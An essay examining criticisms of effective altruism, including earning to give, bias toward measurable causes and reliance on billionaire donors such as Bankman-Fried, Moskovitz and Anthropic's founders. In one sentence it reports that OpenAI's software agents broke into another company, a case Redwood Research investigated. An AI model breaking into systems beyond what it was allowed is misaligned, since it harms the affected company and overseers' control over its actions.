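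Following the rule takes judgement. 80,000 Hours names founding a technology start-up and quantitative trading as two particularly high-earning paths, and Bankman-Fried did both. When he joined Jane Street, he could reasonably have called the job neutral. The page does describe very large fortunes as a special danger, because their owners may behave unethically to protect them. 80,000 Hours recommends independent advisers, proper corporate governance and a plan to let other people help distribute the money, and says it is unsure how far to encourage anyone to try to become extremely rich. The organisation has also turned its attention elsewhere, saying in its review of 2023 to mid-2025 that it was focusing harder on making artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) go well.

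In *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023), Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, defends the principle without relying on any of this history. He argues that helping people indirectly is still helping them. A cosmetic surgeon who pays for malaria nets may do more good than a family doctor, and preferring to be close to the patient would be self-indulgent if fewer people got help as a result. He accepts that perhaps no donation could make up for a career as a hitman, but argues that among permissible jobs, the chance to give more is a good reason to choose the better-paid one.

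That claim still holds after the scandal, because fraud isn't a permissible career on any ordinary view. Chappell adds that critics should consider the harm they could do by being persuasive. If they talk one person out of giving $50,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities, about ten more people will die each year.

He has more difficulty answering critics who think that maximising changes people's idea of what is permissible. Chappell says effective altruists can accept absolute limits on harming others, and that even utilitarians have practical reasons to respect the usual ones. According to Ellison, Bankman-Fried had heard those practical reasons and rejected them. A person who believes that some acts are simply wrong can earn to give without that danger. A strict utilitarian respects the limits only while believing that breaking them turns out badly, and someone who has won several large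 gambles may start to doubt that.

### Measurement and the anti-apartheid movement

To maximise the good, a donor also has to estimate how much good each option would do. McGoey objects that this favours causes with quick, countable results. In her 2022 interview with Gordon-Farleigh, she accepted that counting lives saved is useful in disease control, but said that "not all human affairs are amenable to measurement in the same way". She gave the example of the anti-apartheid movement. A foundation that supported dissident groups in South Africa might have seen no results for many years, yet it would have contributed to one of the best outcomes in modern history. She argued that funders who think only measurement is good will neglect such movements.

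McGoey was talking about the Gates Foundation and had no objection to measurement as such. Foundations also have a better record than her example suggests. The Ford Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund helped pay for the Legal Resources Centre, which opened in Johannesburg in 1979 and fought apartheid laws in court. Big donors can evidently back slow political work when they want to. She could reply that fewer would do so now. The Hedgehog Review (2024) describes effective altruism as only a "ridgeline" in a much wider landscape where foundations make grants conditional on demonstrable results.

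In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), the philosopher Alice Crary applies the complaint more directly to effective altruism. She writes that when the movement's money reached animal advocacy, ratings groups guided by its ideas promoted the organisations they judged effective, and others came under pressure to change their missions to suit the metrics. McGoey saw much the same process among small charities seeking foundation grants. In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott also argue that effective altruists justify their judgements about what is worth funding by claiming technical and scientific expertise.

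Chappell answers that a bias towards the measurable is a mistake by effective altruism's own standards. If it leads donors to do less good, then anyone trying to do the most good should correct for it. He doesn't think a cause needs a randomised trial to support it. Someone who believes that civil rights activism has vastly improved society can cite that record as evidence that similar activism is a good bet now. He also asks why a donor should prefer political change to malaria nets if the evidence as a whole doesn't favour it.

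Srinivasan had anticipated this in 2015, when she asked how anyone could put a value and a probability on becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary. Chappell replies that people who can't make even a rough guess have no good reason to think revolution is a good idea. He is right, but apartheid's opponents didn't need an estimate to know that the system was unjust, and many would have thought it their duty to resist even if they were unlikely to succeed. Chappell allows that people may have special duties to fight injustice in their own society, and says effective altruism comes after those duties are met. A foreign foundation with no such duty would still have to compare the dissidents with everyone else it could help.

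The journalist Kenan Malik made a related criticism in the *Observer* in October 2023. He argued that effective altruists treat symptoms because that is easier than addressing causes, much as food banks relieve hunger without addressing low wages and benefits. Effective altruists replied on the movement's forum that social problems seldom have one known cause, and that critics rarely have a workable reform ready to fund. They also pointed to the movement's work for farm animals, which seeks a systemic change in how humanity treats animals that nobody expects to happen quickly.

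The effects of the movement's longtermist grants are even harder to measure. But the less effective altruists measure results, the more they depend on their own estimates of remote and enormous benefits, as Bankman-Fried did when he reasoned about risk. A malaria charity's backers can find out within a few years that they were wrong, while the dissidents' backers might have waited decades and a donor trying to prevent extinction may never find out.

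## Dependence on a few billionaire donors

Most of effective altruism's money comes from very few people, and critics object to this for three reasons. The movement can suddenly lose much of its income. The donors can decide which causes the movement takes seriously. And when rich people choose how to give their fortunes away, voters lose the chance to decide how much of that wealth to tax and how to spend it. FTX's collapse drew attention to the danger of losing the money, but McGoey is more concerned with the donors' influence and the untaxed wealth.

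### Who pays

Shortly after the collapse, The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* identified Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, as the movement's two main donors. Bankman-Fried had pledged $160 million through the FTX Future Fund. Moskovitz had given more than $440 million through Open Philanthropy, which he and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund. On these figures, a little over a quarter of the two men's combined giving depended on FTX. The movement stood to lose more than this because the Future Fund was only in its first year.

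Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly to show that it now works with other donors too. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced a $165 million health fund with money from the Livelihood Impact Fund, an unnamed private donor and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. But the couple still provide the largest sums. Reid (2026) puts Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures' commitments to GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028, including $2 billion for an expanded malaria programme (*$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

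Small donors far outnumber billionaires. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026) describes tens of thousands of people who give to charities that evaluators such as GiveWell have assessed. About 10,000 people had signed Giving What We Can's pledge by 2025. If each of them gave $10,000 a year, the total would be $100 million, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving has committed to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026.

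A much larger sum may come from Anthropic, the AI company in which FTX once held a stake. It listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). That is about 25 times Coefficient Giving's three-year commitment to GiveWell's recommendations. But Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026) reports that the pledge is nonbinding and that the founders haven't said when they will give the money or to whom. Many employees will also become rich, though they can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

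Anthropic has separately committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The shares would be worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic will wholly own the fund, so the donor will keep control of the gift, although the company rules out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

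Nobody knows how much of this will go to effective altruist causes. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist who now campaigns against the movement, expects billions and, in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Two of the company's founders did become friends partly by discussing which charities do the most good. But the company's example of what its fund might do is to help workers whose jobs AI disrupts, which isn't a traditional priority of the movement.

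### How the money could disappear

The FTX Future Fund's grantees learned within days of FTX's collapse that they might never receive money they had been promised. A similar shock could happen without another fraud, because much of the money the movement expects is in the shares of a few AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, writes that Coefficient Giving's next $40 billion a year depends on two stock-market listings. That figure looks too high for one grant-maker, since Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to all philanthropy. Even so, a fall in AI shares would hit many of the movement's donors at once.

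Some malaria funding now carries the same risk. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces a pledge that ties part of the foundation's future income to how well those investments do.

Unsteady funding does harm even if the total stays the same. Reid says global health donors generally have the most impact when they spread their money evenly over time, so that charities can take the best opportunities each year. Anthropic's staff and founders would add many rich donors to the movement, but their fortunes would rise and fall together.

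### Influence over grantees and causes

McGoey explains donors' influence using what sociologists call institutional isomorphism, the tendency of organisations in the same field to become alike. In her 2022 interview with Gordon-Farleigh, she accepted that the Gates Foundation has a sensible reason to want as many partners as possible behind its goals, but she objected that the whole field loses variety as small charities conform.

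This can happen even if the donor means no harm. It is also a greater danger for effective altruism than for global health as a whole, where the Gates Foundation works alongside governments with much larger budgets. Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, complained about Bankman-Fried's influence three months before FTX failed. The New Republic quotes her as saying that his long podcast interviews had become required listening "because he's the one with all the money".

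In *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, the philosophers Táíwò and Stein make a similar argument about the movement itself. They say its insistence on evidence should have stopped rich donors from spending on whims, but they think longtermism instead gave technology billionaires a respectable reason to fund their pet projects. They point out that Open Philanthropy gave $80 million in 2021 for work on the risks of advanced AI and only $30 million to the Against Malaria Foundation. They also complain that effective altruists have largely ignored calls for participatory funding, in which the people affected by an organisation's work share control of it.

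The comparison is misleading because one side is a whole field and the other is a single charity. Open Philanthropy had announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations that year, so global health got far more than AI did. Táíwò and Stein are still right about who had the power, because the people those grants were meant to help had no say in either amount.

The AI money could create a more direct conflict of interest. Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated a break-in by OpenAI's software agents at another company, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan. If AI companies' shareholders pay for more of this work, researchers will depend on people who lose money when the findings are bad for those companies.

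### Taxes and voluntary giving

McGoey's objection to voluntary giving would apply even if every donor chose excellent causes. She argues that the state has an obligation to the public, and that philanthropists "can't 'self-tax' through voluntary giving". She thinks conservative governments like large foundations both for their money and because they make it seem that private solutions can meet public needs. She wants to redistribute wealth through higher taxes on the rich, and to give the public more say over the state's part in creating large fortunes.

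"It's the public's money," McGoey told Gordon-Farleigh, which is partly true in a literal sense in the United States. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) say in *Gilded Giving 2026*, a report from the left-wing Institute for Policy Studies, that taxpayers subsidise up to 73 cents of every dollar an ultra-wealthy American gives to charity. A donor who gives away shares that have risen in value can deduct the gift from taxable income, avoid capital gains tax and reduce a future estate tax bill. At the maximum rate, a $1 billion gift would cost the public $730 million in lost taxes. But many very rich people avoid much of that tax without giving anything away, so the real loss is often smaller. The institute also discloses a grant from the Wallace Global Fund, which is some evidence against McGoey's picture of conformity, because the fund is a foundation supporting critics of foundations.

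The New Republic accuses effective altruists of avoiding topics that might offend billionaires. It found five posts on economic inequality on the movement's forum, compared with 39 on blockchain and 205 on wild animal welfare. This is weak evidence, since the movement's work on global poverty addresses the largest inequality of all. Bankman-Fried's conduct is better evidence. He gave about $37 million to Democrats in the 2022 election cycle, but had warned that their proposed tax on billionaires could cause "hugely negative collateral damage". The magazine concedes that rich donors to left-leaning non-profits are just as reluctant to fund research on reviving the labour movement, so the problem isn't specific to effective altruism.

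The movement's donors do pay for political change when they believe in it. Olvera (2026) writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that effective altruism was the first big funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for laws that allow more housing. More housing may well help poorer tenants, but the campaign is also an example of rich donors influencing public policy.

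Higher taxes in rich countries, as McGoey proposes, wouldn't automatically pay for malaria nets in poor ones. Governments have recently been cutting such aid. Coefficient Giving says that total aid fell by more than 20 per cent in 2025, and its new health fund will advise poorer countries on how to adapt. Here private donors stepped in after governments had cut back, so they didn't displace a public decision. McGoey could reply that governments find such cuts easier when a billionaire seems ready to help.

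### The defence of billionaire giving

Chappell, who defends earning to give, argues that as long as billionaires exist, everyone should prefer them to spend their money in ways that help people. He says people can hold this view and still campaign for a more equal system. In his view, those who think billionaire philanthropy always does more harm than good should want billionaires to make voluntary payments to the US Treasury instead, and he doubts that many critics want this. He adds that denouncing effective altruism can give "moral cover" to comfortable people who don't want to donate.

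McGoey could accept most of this. She claims that admiration for donors protects the system that made them rich, not that a billionaire should buy a yacht instead of malaria nets. Chappell replies that political judgements of this kind are prone to bias and should have to meet a high bar before they override good moral arguments. But he says that philosophers have no special expertise in the political effects of moral ideas, and he explicitly leaves aside whether reliance on a few billionaires distorts the movement's organisations.

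In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that billionaires often got more abuse for giving money away than for keeping it, which gave them a reason to keep it. He said that criticising a donor doesn't redistribute any wealth, but if it discourages even a few large gifts, many people may die. It is hard to know how often criticism has this effect. Bill Gates promised in 2025 to give away almost his whole fortune by 2045, despite years of criticism, including McGoey's book.

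Singer says that, by GiveWell's figures, donors have directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives, or about one life for every $4,100. Olvera gives the same number of lives and says most are those of young children in poor countries.

These are estimates, because nobody can identify which children would have died without help. For malaria nets, GiveWell starts with randomised trials that measured how much nets reduce child deaths, and applies the result to the death rate where a charity works. It then adjusts for factors such as worn-out nets, mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide and money that other funders would have provided anyway.

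As a simplified example of the calculation, suppose nets protect 100,000 young children for two years in a place where 1 per cent of them would otherwise die each year. Without nets, about 2,000 would die. If nets prevent 15 per cent of these deaths, they save 300 lives. If other funders would have bought a third of the nets, the charity gets credit for 200. At a total cost of $1 million, that is $5,000 per life saved.

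Several of these inputs are judgements, and trials in one place may not predict results in another. But even if GiveWell's total were ten times too high, the donations would still have saved 34,000 people.

That is a strong answer to anyone who thinks the giving achieves nothing. It also partly answers the complaint that donors choose the causes, by showing they have chosen well in global health. But it doesn't apply to their spending on AI, and it can't show that voluntary gifts are a fair substitute for taxes. *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, accepts that GiveWell does more good than harm but describes the wider movement as "captured intellectually by the economic interests of Billionaires".

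GiveWell's estimate of lives saved makes the danger of losing billionaire donors' money look worse, because the more good these donors do, the more people will suffer if they stop giving. Chappell notes that Open Philanthropy alone regranted $350 million, which means that many of the lives in GiveWell's total depended on one couple's fortune.

### The dispute of late 2026

Singer was answering the Trump administration, not McGoey. The US Department of War had posted that it was focused on "Americanism, not effective altruism", and he says an internal White House memo accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families". He thinks effective altruists' warnings about AI provoked these attacks. In their defence he cites The Economist, whose October cover called effective altruism "this century's biggest idea". He says the magazine also found that most people familiar with the movement's tenets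 support it. But people who know a movement's ideas well are probably more likely than others to sympathise with it, and its popularity doesn't settle whether a few donors have too much power.

McGoey appears to have taken no part in the dispute herself, but other critics returned to her themes. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, says effective altruists didn't invent cost-effective philanthropy, much as McGoey had said of Gates.

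In *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself*, published in Jacobin on 23 November 2026, Jacob Davis writes that Coefficient Giving made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million (58 per cent) went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million (18 per cent) to global health and development. Davis objects less to the movement's principles than McGoey does, and he accepts that the Against Malaria Foundation is a better choice than many charities. But he complains that effective altruists have put the comfort of their own circle ahead of their principles, with AI safety money paying for a "dizzying number" of conferences, think tanks and fellowships.

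Davis also argues that AI safety fails the movement's own tests, which favour problems that are neglected and tractable as well as important. He says nobody has a reliable technical plan for safe AI, and that a field whose leading company, Anthropic, is worth $1.5 trillion can't be neglected. The argument about neglect is weak because investors value Anthropic mainly for the products it can sell, and only part of its spending goes on safety. The lack of a plan is a better reason for doubt, but it could also be a reason to fund more research. Davis's strongest point is that some safety research has made AI systems more capable, which many effective altruists consider dangerous in itself.

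Coefficient Giving announced its extra $3.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations a week after the article appeared. Its commitment for 2026 alone is $1 billion, more than all its grants in 2025, although it had paid out only about $373 million of this by the end of November. Unless its AI grants grow as fast, global health will get a much larger share than Davis reported. But Coefficient Giving had originally allocated just $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, and Reid says the increase is "driven primarily by Dustin and Cari's wish" to spend faster.
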